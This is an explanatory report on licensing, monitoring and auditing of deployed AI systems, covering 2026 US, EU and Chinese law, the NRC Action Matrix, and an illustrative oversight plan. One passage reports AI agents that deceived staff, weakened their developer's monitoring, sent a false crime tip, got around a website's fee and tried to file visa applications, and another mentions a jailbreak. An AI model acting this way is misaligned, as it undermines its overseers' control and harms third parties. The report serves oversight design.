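# Heightened monitoring and auditing of licensed AI systems after release

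## Licensing, monitoring and auditing: basic terms and the law in 2026

Heightened oversight is monitoring and auditing, beyond what every licensed AI system receives, that a regulator imposes on a system after release because of its risk or record. The regulator may require continuous data on failures, set thresholds at which the developer must act, review the system more often than others, and send outside experts to examine it without warning. Regulators of banks, medicines and nuclear plants have worked this way for decades.

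Most of the arrangements for licensing, monitoring and auditing AI are not yet in operation. No American law on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) requires a licence to develop or offer a model. Illinois will require yearly outside audits of the largest developers from 2028, and a bill in Congress would license some of the auditors. Under both, the developer hires the auditor, and an auditor who depends on the developer for income has a reason to be lenient.

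### What a licence adds to a legal duty

Under an ordinary legal duty, people can act without first getting permission and are punished if they breach the duty. A firm may, for example, put a chatbot on the market without a licence. If the chatbot breaks the law, an enforcer has to discover the breach, gather evidence and usually go to court, while the chatbot keeps running.

A licence is permission to develop or offer an AI system. It carries conditions, and the regulator can restrict, suspend or withdraw it. A firm may not operate without a licence, so it has to produce evidence first. The regulator can also set conditions for a single licence holder, and tighten them later, without waiting for the legislature to amend a statute.

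This report illustrates these ideas with an invented system, the "example assistant". It handles 10 million conversations a day and earns its developer $2 billion a year. When the regulator licensed it, 10 conversations in every million contained a serious failure, meaning conduct that the licence forbids because it could do grave harm. The licence sets a ceiling of 20 per million. At the time of licensing, the rate was equivalent to 100 serious failures a day, or 36,500 a year. At the ceiling, it would be 200 a day, or 73,000 a year.

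Suspending the licence would cost the developer about $5.5 million in revenue a day and cut off a very large number of users, nearly all of whom had no trouble. A regulator will hesitate to suspend it just because the rate has reached 22 per million, and the developer knows this. Heightened oversight lets the regulator tighten the licence's conditions while leaving it in place.

### Developers, models and auditors

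Like a bank charter, a developer licence covers the whole firm, including its management, security and safety framework (its written account of how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models). If the regulator withdraws the licence, everything the firm offers has to stop. A model licence covers one product, much as a drug approval does, so the firm can still sell its other products if the regulator withdraws it. The example assistant holds a model licence.

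An auditor's licence permits its holder to examine AI developers and their models. If a regulator withdraws the licence, the auditor leaves the market, but the AI system keeps running. American bills call the licence holder an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that government licenses or accredits to assess AI developers.

It matters a great deal which of these a law creates, because licence conditions bind whoever holds the licence. A regulator that licenses only auditors can require better audit methods, but it needs some other legal power to get daily failure data from a developer.

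Registration can also be mistaken for licensing. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill, would bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model unless it files a disclosure statement, renews it every year and pays a fee. The statement lists the firm's names, addresses, principal owners and contact persons. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who receives it, would have no power under the bill to refuse it on safety grounds.

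The FRONTIER Act applies licensing in the full sense only to auditors. Under the bill, an organization that wants to act as an IVO must submit a plan setting out its benchmarks, its methods and the qualifications of its staff. The Under Secretary may license it only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate. The Under Secretary must later revoke the licence if, among other grounds, he or she finds that changes in the technology have made the organization's methods obsolete.

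### Monitoring, evaluation, audit and inspection

Post-deployment monitoring means continually collecting and analyzing data on how a released system behaves and how people use it. For the example assistant, software and human reviewers would look for serious failures among each day's 10 million conversations and track the failure rate over time.

An evaluation is a test under conditions that the tester controls. The tester, often the developer, gives the assistant perhaps 5,000 prepared requests and scores the answers. Evaluations can take place before or after release. They show how the assistant responds to those requests, but little about how often real users make similar ones.

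An audit is a bounded examination by outsiders who have access to non-public information and report what they find. Auditors of the assistant might draw their own sample of raw conversations, recount the failures, interview the staff who run the monitoring, and report whether the developer's figure of 10 per million is accurate. An inspection is an examination by the regulator's own officials, who rely on a legal power to enter premises, ask questions and copy records. An auditor's access may instead depend on a contract with the developer.

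In practice, these activities support one another, since auditors run evaluations and inspectors use monitoring data to decide where to look. An unannounced audit is timed like an inspection, so the developer does not know beforehand when the auditors will come, and often does not know what they will examine.

Audits also differ in what the auditor checks, as the two examinations in the FRONTIER Act show. In the yearly "audit", an outside party checks whether a large developer has complied with its own safety framework. In the "assessment", which applies only to very large developers, a licensed IVO judges whether the framework and the developer's practices are adequate to limit catastrophic risk. A developer could pass the audit and fail the assessment, since a framework that requires little is easy to follow. Both are audits in the sense used here, so a reader of an audit report needs to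 know which kind it describes.

### Why testing before release cannot settle the matter

Serious failures in a good system are rare, so estimating their rate requires a very large sample. If failures occur independently at rate *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* conversations is about e^(−*np*). Suppose the regulator wants 95 percent confidence that the example assistant stays below its ceiling of 20 per million, and will accept only a test with no failures. The test then needs about 150,000 conversations, because a system exactly at the ceiling would average three failures in that many and would show none only 5 percent of the time.

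The assistant would probably fail the test even though its true failure rate is half the ceiling. At 10 serious failures per million conversations, a test of 150,000 conversations would contain 1.5 on average, and the chance of seeing none is 22 percent. A longer test would be fairer but would cost more. Once in use, the assistant handles 150,000 conversations in about 22 minutes. Over a whole day it would produce about 100 serious failures, compared with 200 at the ceiling, and that difference is hard to miss if somebody is finding and counting them.

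Choosing what to test is harder than getting a large enough sample, because the tester has to imagine what could go wrong. Incidents that developers disclosed in autumn 2026 suggest how much a tester can fail to foresee. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists several from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models: its AI agents had given a false tip about a homicide in Philadelphia, got around a state website's charge for public data, and tried to file visa applications with the State Department. OpenAI reported that its agents, while doing internal coding tasks, had tried to deceive staff and had taken steps to weaken the company's monitoring. The OpenAI case matters for oversight because it arose in internal work, which a check at public release does not cover, and because it involved the system meant to catch such conduct.

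The system also changes after release. Developers add features, connect new tools and allow customers to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data. The FRONTIER Act would require a transparency report on the model with each larger change, or "substantial modification". Under the bill, an IVO would also have to file a supplemental report within seven days if new information or an unexpected capability undermined its earlier conclusion that a developer was managing its risks acceptably.

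Testing before release is still useful, because it is the only check that can stop a dangerous system before anyone outside the company is exposed to it. But a licence based only on those tests becomes less informative about the system with every update.

### From the licensing proposals of 2023 to the laws of 2026

The modern case for licensing frontier AI dates from 2023. *Frontier AI Regulation*, published that July by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, argued that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to make a deployed model reliably safe, and that capabilities spread quickly once a model is out. It proposed safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and a way to enforce compliance, with licences as one option. The proposed standards already included monitoring after deployment.

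Two months later Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for an American AI law, which Congress never enacted. Under it, an independent oversight body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would have to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting, and the body could audit applicants.

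At the state level, California's SB 53 instead follows an approach that *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) sets out. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so they design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies verify their claims. New York and Illinois passed similar laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, defends mandated transparency as the right starting point, arguing that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. That is a good argument against writing technical requirements into a statute, but a weaker one against licences, since a regulator can revise a licence's conditions as the technology changes.

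The US federal government has relied mainly on voluntary measures. In a letter quoted in Tech Policy Press' *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), 62 conservative nonprofit executives, faith leaders, professors and policymakers asked the White House for mandatory "government approval of frontier AI systems before they are released". The executive order that followed in June instead called on developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In September, the heads of six companies signed an accord with President Trump that commits participants to internal controls and independent external auditors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

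The federal government has nonetheless taken AI models off the public market. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that export controls imposed in June forced Anthropic to remove public access, and that the administration lifted the controls on two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, around the start of July. The government could therefore withdraw a model that had no licence, using a tool made for trade policy. A licensing law would state in advance what a developer must do to keep its permission and how it can regain it.

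### Where the law stands in December 2026

| Law or bill | Status and dates | Who is covered | What it licenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026; starts 2027, audits from 1 January 2028 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ training operations; main duties fall on those with over $500 million yearly revenue | Nothing; requires yearly outside audits |
| California SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025; in force since January 2026 | Same thresholds as Illinois | Nothing |
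| California SB 813 | Signed 9 September 2026; starts 1 January 2027 | IVOs, and developers who choose to use them | Auditors, through voluntary certification |
| California AB 1405 | Signed 9 September 2026 | AI auditors | Nothing; registers auditors |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027; registration open | Large frontier developers with over $500 million yearly revenue | Nothing; registers developers |
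| EU AI Act, as amended | In force since August 2024; amendment in force since 27 July 2026; high-risk duties start 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Providers and users of AI systems in the EU; providers of general-purpose models | No developers; some high-risk systems need an outside certificate |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bill, introduced 23 July 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ training operations, in three tiers by size | Auditors; developers file a yearly disclosure statement |
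| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft of 4 June 2026 | AI developers, under national standards | No licence in effect; the FRONTIER Act grew out of this draft |

Accounts of the Illinois law differ on when it takes effect. The law firm Cooley gives 1 January 2028 as the effective date, but later ties that date to the audit requirement. The Paypers (November 2026), in *New York RAISE Act*, says the law starts at the beginning of 2027, and the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, dates the audits from 2028. These accounts are consistent if developers' other duties begin in 2027 and the audits a year later. The audit requirement distinguishes the Illinois law from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, neither of which, Cooley notes, requires an independent audit of the developer's compliance.

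California is setting standards for AI auditors but does not yet place a general duty on frontier developers to hire one. SB 53, signed in 2025 (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*), requires developers to publish their frameworks and report incidents. A year later, SB 813 set up a voluntary framework under which the state's Government Operations Agency will oversee independent verification organisations (IVOs) and set requirements for their expertise and independence (Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). AB 1405, signed the same day, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to the trade publication CIO Dive.

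At the federal level, nothing has passed. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the 269-page Great American AI Act as a draft for public comment (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026). It would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act is a stand-alone bill drawn from that draft (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). It was referred to two House committees the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). At the start of November, Lau and colleagues still described the FRONTIER Act as a proposal.

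Bills that have not passed die when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, judge that the shape of any AI legislation is still unclear. Anthropic's rival draft bill, which leaked in October, would have evaluators register with the Commerce Department, which would have to ask a federal court to block a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model by emergency order, and such orders would be the executive branch's only means of restricting a model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

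If passed, the FRONTIER Act would also put the state laws in the table in doubt. It would bar states from adopting or enforcing requirements that place new substantive obligations on AI developers in transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Illinois's audits are clearly among the requirements this would cover.

A developer's size tier determines how much of the bill would apply to it. A "large" developer has had over $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Suppose a firm trains a frontier model and earns all its revenue, $6 billion over three years, from the example assistant. It meets the higher revenue test, but to meet the spending test it would have to spend an average of over $3.3 billion a year on development, well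 above what it earns. If it spends at least $1 billion but less than $10 billion over the three years, it would undergo the yearly compliance audit, but no licensed IVO would have to judge whether its safety framework is adequate.

### Approval before release in other countries

China comes closest to requiring approval before release. Under its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, a provider whose public service could shape opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China publishes lists of services that have completed the filing, which in practice works as permission to launch. The process concentrates on what a service may tell the public and does not cover models a company keeps for internal use. In September 2026 China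 also issued version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework (Buza and Yönt Gökcen, 2026, *Global Digital Policy Roundup*); earlier versions were non-binding guidance. In the same month, 20 governments and the European Union adopted *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to carry out a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before they put the system on the market. For some systems, a notified body, which is an outside organization designated by a national authority, must do the check and issue a certificate, which it can later suspend or withdraw. This certificate is close to a model licence. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) describes a postponement that delays these duties until the end of 2027 at the earliest. General-purpose models, such as those behind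 the main chatbots, need no approval before release.

Vietnam's AI law goes further for systems it classes as high-risk. According to Cooley, their providers must complete conformity assessments, audits and independent testing before deployment and again after any significant change.

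## When oversight is stepped up, what follows a finding, and when it ends

A regulator that can tighten a licence's conditions needs rules for doing so. If it decides each case afresh, the developer cannot predict the consequences of a month of poor performance, and every decision becomes a negotiation. Some regulators instead publish a list of the events that trigger closer oversight, the response at each level of concern, and what the licence holder must show to return to ordinary oversight.

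### What starts heightened oversight

Two triggers need no evidence that anything has gone wrong. The first is capability. If tests before release show that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software, the regulator can impose heightened oversight from the first day. The second is a substantial modification. Under the FRONTIER Act, this can include releasing a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which others can use to run the model), but a change counts only if it calls for a fresh assessment of catastrophic risk. A licence can set a lower threshold. The example assistant's licence might count any update that lets it spend users' money.

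The remaining triggers come from the system's record, most obviously a serious incident. In the US House bill, "critical safety incidents" include theft of a model's weights, loss of control of the model, and deception by the model that subverts its developer's monitoring and materially raises catastrophic risk. A developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours, and tell law enforcement within 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Under Secretary could then order a very large developer to obtain an extra assessment, regardless of the normal schedule.

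A threshold lets the regulator decide in advance what failure rate is serious enough to trigger the stated response, so nobody has to argue about seriousness once the rate passes the threshold. Deciding where to set it is itself a statistical problem.

A poor audit should count as grounds for stepping up oversight even when the reported failure rate is below the ceiling. Suppose the example assistant's developer reports 14 serious failures per million conversations, and auditors who recount a sample find that the developer's monitoring misses a third of serious failures. The true rate is then about 21, which is above the ceiling of 20. The regulator also can no longer rely on the developer's figures to judge whether the failure rate is improving.

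A whistleblower's report is an allegation, so it should start an examination, not a penalty. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would let an incident report or a whistleblower's disclosure prompt a for-cause examination. Requiring proof first would make whistleblowers' reports nearly useless, because insiders may know something is wrong without having the documents to prove it.

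### From a corrective plan to loss of the licence

The mildest response is a corrective plan, in which the developer states what went wrong, how and by when it will fix it, and what measurement will show that the fix worked. The FRONTIER Act sets a timetable for a similar process. After an IVO delivers an assessment report, the developer has 14 days to describe in writing what it has done or will do about the recommendations. The IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether the developer's response is enough. The developer must send the Under Secretary a summary, with the IVO's opinion, within 30 days of receiving the report.

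The bill would penalize a developer that fails to file these documents or misstates something important in them, but it does not expressly require the developer to do what the IVO recommended. One clause directs the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, but it appears among the rules for licensing IVOs and may apply only to them. A licence can close this gap by making the accepted plan one of its conditions, so that missing a date in the plan is a breach of the licence.

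The next step is to restrict use. Suppose the example assistant's failure rate has risen to 30 per million, or 300 failures a day, and a new web-browsing tool, used in 5 percent of conversations, accounts for 200 of them. Switching off the tool would bring the rate back to about 10 per million and leave the other 95 percent of conversations unchanged. This works only if the developer's data are detailed enough to locate the fault. Otherwise the regulator has to choose between tolerating the failures and stopping the whole service.

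Suspension stops the service temporarily. It suits cases where the regulator cannot confine a fault, or where the developer will not hand over the data needed to find it. The order should state what would end the suspension. Withdrawal ends the permission altogether, so the developer has to apply again. Engineers can repair most technical faults, so withdrawal makes most sense against a developer that keeps failing to carry out its plans or that misleads the regulator, because a regulator cannot oversee a firm whose reports it does not believe.

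The regulator should be free to skip steps. A model that is helping someone build a weapon should not get a corrective plan first.

### The Action Matrix for nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has the most complete existing system for stepping up oversight in stages, a table called the Action Matrix, which it has used since 2000. The NRC assigns every operating reactor to one of five columns. The higher the column number, the more the agency inspects and the more senior the officials who take part.

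Under the current rules, which the NRC (2026) issued on 14 May, the column depends on two kinds of input. Operators report performance indicators, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, every quarter, and inspectors add findings from their own work. The NRC gives each input a colour for its safety significance: green for very low, white for low, yellow for the next level up, and red for high.

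| Column | What places a reactor there | Extra inspection | Who meets the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All inputs green, apart from white findings that the operator identified itself | None beyond the baseline programme | No special meeting |
| 2 | Any other white inputs | Review of the operator's analysis of causes and its repairs | Branch chief or division director |
| 3 | One yellow input | The same, plus an independent check of how far the problem extends | Regional administrator |
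| 4 | More than one yellow input, or one red | Review of the whole decline, including safety culture | The agency's executive director; the commissioners, normally within six months |
| 5 | The NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the operator can or will protect the public | The reactor must shut down | The executive director and the commissioners |

The extra inspections differ in how far the NRC relies on the operator's own assessment. In Column 2, the NRC mainly checks that the operator's repairs are prompt and effective. Under the NRC's *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 3 (Degraded Performance) Inputs* (2021), inspectors also assess for themselves how widely the fault and its causes extend. In Column 4, the operator is expected to commission a third-party assessment of its safety culture, and the NRC also examines whether its own oversight responded properly while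 the plant was declining. An AI regulator should review its own oversight in the same way, since a system that reaches the highest level of scrutiny has usually passed several earlier checks.

The rules for dating findings prevent operators from gaining by delay. In one of the NRC's worked examples, a reactor is in Column 3 because of a yellow finding, which the agency closes in the middle of the first quarter. In March inspectors identify another apparent violation, and months later the NRC rates it yellow too. The second finding counts from 1 January, the start of the quarter in which inspectors identified it. The two findings therefore overlap, and the reactor moves to Column 4. A finding under appeal still counts until the NRC notifies the operator in writing that it has changed the rating.

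A reactor leaves a column when it passes the extra inspection. Before 2023 a finding also had to count for four quarters, but now it counts only until the operator has satisfied every objective of the inspection. If an indicator returns to green before the inspectors have finished, the NRC opens a "parallel" finding of the original colour, which keeps the reactor in the same column. It does this because one good quarter could be luck, and the inspection is meant to establish that the operator has dealt with the cause.

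Leaving Column 4 is harder. The NRC sends the operator a confirmatory action letter that lists the operator's commitments as clearly and objectively as possible. The reactor stays in Column 4 until inspectors have confirmed each item, even if no findings remain open. For up to two years afterwards, the regional office may continue some of the closer oversight, including up to 200 hours of direct inspection.

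Officials can depart from the table, but the executive director must approve each departure and inform the commissioners, which leaves a record of these decisions.

The matrix has not always led to quick corrections. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), an advocacy group that follows nuclear safety, found that nearly 20 percent of reactors had spent at least 40 percent of the previous ten years in the worse columns. It argued that good oversight detects a decline early and gets it corrected fast. More recent results look much better. For 2025, the NRC (2026) placed 90 of 95 reactors in Column 1, five in Column 2 and none in a worse column.

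The rules have since become looser. Under the October 2024 version of the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program*, three white inputs in the same area of safety at the same time moved a reactor to Column 3. Since May 2026 a reactor can collect any number of white inputs and stay in Column 2. White findings that the operator identified itself no longer move the reactor out of Column 1. There is a good argument for the second change, because an operator that is penalized for reporting its own faults will look for fewer of them. The first change is harder to defend, because several small faults at once are often the earliest sign that management is getting worse. An AI regulator would do better to follow the older rule.

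The NRC has also cut the inspections whose findings go into the matrix. According to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, a vote in March 2026, together with earlier and proposed changes, reduces baseline inspection hours by 38 percent. The agency's reasons include 25 years of improving performance and several areas where inspectors spent many hours and found very little. The cuts may be justified, but fewer hours will tend to produce fewer findings, so a Column 1 rating in 2027 will be somewhat weaker evidence of good performance than one in 2025.

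### What does not carry over to AI

The nuclear calendar is far too slow for AI systems. Operators submit their indicators about 21 days after a quarter ends, so a fault that begins on the first day of a quarter may not appear in them for 112 days. If the example assistant's failure rate rose to 30 per million that day, the assistant would produce 33,600 serious failures before the regulator saw the indicators. An AI developer can count failures daily and reverse an update within hours, so the ladder can work in days.

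Faults are also harder to rate in AI systems than in nuclear plants. Nuclear engineers can estimate how much a broken pump raises the chance of damage to the reactor core, and the colour ratings are based partly on such estimates. Nobody can yet calculate how much a flaw in a chatbot's safeguards raises the chance of a disaster, so an AI regulator has to rely on counts of failures, written definitions of severity and, for rare dangers, expert judgement.

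The NRC's exit rule assumes the operator can find the cause. AI developers sometimes can, for example when a failure starts with a particular update. In other cases they retrain the model and the failure stops, but they cannot explain why it occurred or be sure it will not return in another form. The exit test then has to depend more on results: a low failure rate over a long period, and tests by outsiders who look for the same fault in situations the developer did not train on.

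An AI developer can replace a model under heightened oversight with a successor that has a clean record, much faster than a utility could replace a reactor. The oversight level therefore has to stay with the service when the model changes. The FRONTIER Act does this for its emergency orders, which would normally also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. No order can fully recall a model whose weights the developer has published, since other people already hold copies.

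The main obstacle to placing inspectors on site is money. The NRC keeps two resident inspectors at each operating nuclear plant. ARI proposes a standing team for AI developers, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks.

### Fines and emergency powers in AI law

Fines are the main sanction in the American laws and bills. The FRONTIER Act would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation of its transparency and assessment duties, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately. Those duties include following the developer's own safety framework, so a large developer could be fined for breaking rules it wrote itself. Operating without the required disclosure statement would carry a smaller fine of $10,000 a day. New York's RAISE Act sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, The Paypers reports. Neither New York nor Illinois has a licensing scheme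 for AI, so neither can withdraw a licence as a sanction.

For the example assistant, a single fine of $1 million would equal four or five hours of revenue. If each day counted as a separate violation, a 30-day breach could cost $30 million, or about 18 percent of revenue over that period. Whether such fines deter violations also depends on the chance of getting caught.

Emergency powers are for dangers too urgent to be handled with fines. The three main American proposals differ mostly in how soon a court gets involved. The Next Web reports that under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk (*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, October 2026).

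| | FRONTIER Act | ARI blueprint | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | The Secretary of Commerce | Senior officials in offices that the statute names | A federal court, at the government's request |
| What they must show | Imminent catastrophic risk; a preliminary determination is enough at first | For a court to uphold the order, substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm | Imminent catastrophic risk |
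| How long an order lasts without a court | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | 72 hours, unless the government petitions a court in that time | No order without a court |

The FRONTIER Act gives the executive branch the most discretion. The Secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing an order, but could skip this step if the danger was too imminent. The developer could apply for a hearing within 10 days. The Secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide, and would have to show that adequate evidence supports the order. Courts could not review the provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. Violating an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

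A mistaken provisional order that ran its full 45 days would cost the example assistant's developer about $247 million in revenue. Under ARI's blueprint, an order that lapsed after 72 hours would cost about $16 million. The order would last longer if the government went to court, but it would still lapse after a fixed period without a ruling. Anthropic's draft protects the developer best against a mistaken order, but the model keeps running while the government prepares its case and the judge considers it, which is a serious weakness in a power meant for imminent catastrophes. ARI's sequence seems the best of the three because officials can act at once but must defend their decision to a judge within days.

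The FRONTIER Act is the more careful proposal on how an order ends. Each order would have to state the criteria for lifting it and describe any corrective action that would remove the danger. The Secretary would have to lift the order once the developer met the criteria, and would have 14 days to answer an application to lift it.

None of these powers would help with an ordinary breach of a licence. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a material contribution to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. If the example assistant ran at 30 failures per million, 50% above its ceiling, it would probably fall far short of that threshold. So the regulator would need the power to restrict or suspend it under the licence itself.

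### The restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6

In June 2026 the US government restricted the models of two developers without publishing any criteria. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the directive covered foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone.

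The government's reason was national security. According to the risk-intelligence firm RANE (2026), the order reportedly followed a report from Amazon about a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that gave access to Mythos 5, and the White House worried that China could reach the model. Anthropic's account, which the law firm Greenberg Traurig summarizes, concerns the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. The company called the issue narrow and said that it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. The two accounts differ on which model had the problem, and a written finding would have settled this.

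Two weeks later, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners before any wider release. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview to around 20 companies. The government had approved their participation, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said only that it had told the government about the partners' participation, according to MLex's *OpenAI announces 'limited preview' of GPT-5.6 at White House's request* (2026).

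The administration reportedly wanted to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before hostile users got hold of the model. But it was unclear what a customer had to show to gain access, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026).

The limits on GPT-5.6 ended about a week after the controls on Anthropic's models. A White House official then denied that the government had cleared GPT-5.6. "No such permission is required or granted," said the official, quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), who pointed to the executive order of 2 June, which bars mandatory federal licensing or preclearance of AI models. By this account, OpenAI had accepted the limits voluntarily. But it had just watched the government force a competitor's models off the market, which must have made the request harder to refuse.

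*Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (Combs, 2026) reports swift opposition. OpenAI complied but said, in a statement quoted by the German broadcaster DW, that it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default". ARI, which wants stricter regulation than the industry does, objected that the administration was preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria". Both would like to know the rules in advance.

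The government had a case for acting fast and for keeping quiet about a jailbreak that others could copy. But officials could have withheld every technical detail and still said what level of danger justifies a restriction, who decides, and what the developer must do to have the restriction lifted. The FRONTIER Act takes this approach by requiring the Secretary to publish final orders with sensitive parts redacted.

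The bill might not have prevented the June episode, though. It bans restrictions by other means only when they are based on imminent catastrophic risk, and a government that cited foreign access to the technology could argue that it acted for a different reason.

### An oversight plan for the example assistant

The plan below sets out these rules as a regulator could attach them to the example assistant's licence. Rates are serious failures per million conversations, averaged over seven days unless otherwise noted in the table. The numbers are illustrative.

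| Level | What puts the assistant there | What the developer must do | How the assistant leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary oversight | Rate of 15 or less and no open findings | Report the rate every week | |
| 1. Closer watch | Rate above 15, a substantial modification, a newly found dangerous capability or a poor audit | Notify the regulator within two days, report daily, and file a plan within 14 days | Outside auditors confirm the repair or the safety of the change, and the rate stays at 12 or less for 30 days |
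| 2. Restricted use | Rate above 20, a serious incident, three open findings at once or a missed date in a plan | Within 24 hours, switch off the faulty feature or reverse the latest update | The same, but for 60 days |
| 3. Suspension | Rate above 40 on any single day, or still above 20 after 14 days of restricted use | Stop the service and give auditors full access | The regulator approves a restart at level 2 after outside tests |
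| 4. Withdrawal | A second suspension for the same cause within a year, or deliberate concealment | End the service | A new licence application |

Four rules apply at every level:

- A whistleblower's report opens a for-cause examination within five days, and the result decides the level.
- A minor fault that the developer finds, reports and repairs by itself does not count as an open finding.
- The level carries over to any model that replaces the current one.
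- For six months after the assistant returns to ordinary oversight, auditors check twice the usual number of conversations.

The exit rate of 12 is lower than the entry rate of 15 so that the assistant does not switch repeatedly between levels when its rate stays close to a single number.

Suppose an update raises the rate overnight from 10 to 26, and the monitoring catches every failure. The seven-day average passes 15 on the third day and 20 on the fifth. By then the update has caused about 800 extra serious failures. The developer reverses it on the sixth day, and a week later the average is back at 10. The assistant still stays at level 2 while the developer works out what in the update caused the failures and auditors check its explanation. It can return to ordinary oversight around day 72 at the earliest.

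## What is monitored after release and where the data come from

The oversight plan for the example assistant depends on the assistant's rate of serious failures. Nobody can measure this rate directly, so the developer has to estimate it, mostly from records it keeps itself. A regulator therefore needs to know what each kind of record can show, who controls it, and how a developer could make the results look better than they are.

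### NIST's six categories

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitoring after release into six categories. The report, NIST AI 800-4, comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement standards, and draws on 87 papers and three workshops with officials, companies and researchers. The measures in the right-hand column below are illustrations for the example assistant.

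| Category | What it covers | A measure for the example assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Serious failures per million conversations, for each version and feature |
| Operational | Whether the service and its infrastructure run consistently | Share of conversations with a complete log, including every tool the assistant used |
| Human factors | How people and the system affect each other, and the quality of its outputs | Share of sampled conversations in which the assistant agrees with a user's false belief |
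| Security | Weakness against attacks and misuse | Successful jailbreaks per million conversations |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, standards and policies | Share of reportable incidents that reach the regulator on time |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people and society | Share of users, in a yearly survey, who rely on the assistant alone for medical decisions |

The licence's limit of 20 per million covers only the first row. An assistant could stay well below that limit while agreeing with more and more users when they are wrong, so the regulator should ask for at least one measure from each category.

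The workshop participants described few settled methods and a lack of trusted standards, and said that it is often unclear what to measure. One participant asked whether "continuous" monitoring is really continuous. Many measures suit only one use of a system, which makes it hard to compare systems. Developers often lack reliable examples of correct and incorrect answers to check a live system against, and they have no agreed way to set a baseline or decide how large a change should prompt a review.

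Participants said that thorough monitoring is expensive, especially when people have to check the results, and that qualified staff are hard to find. Companies also have little reason to publish what they discover about their own faults.

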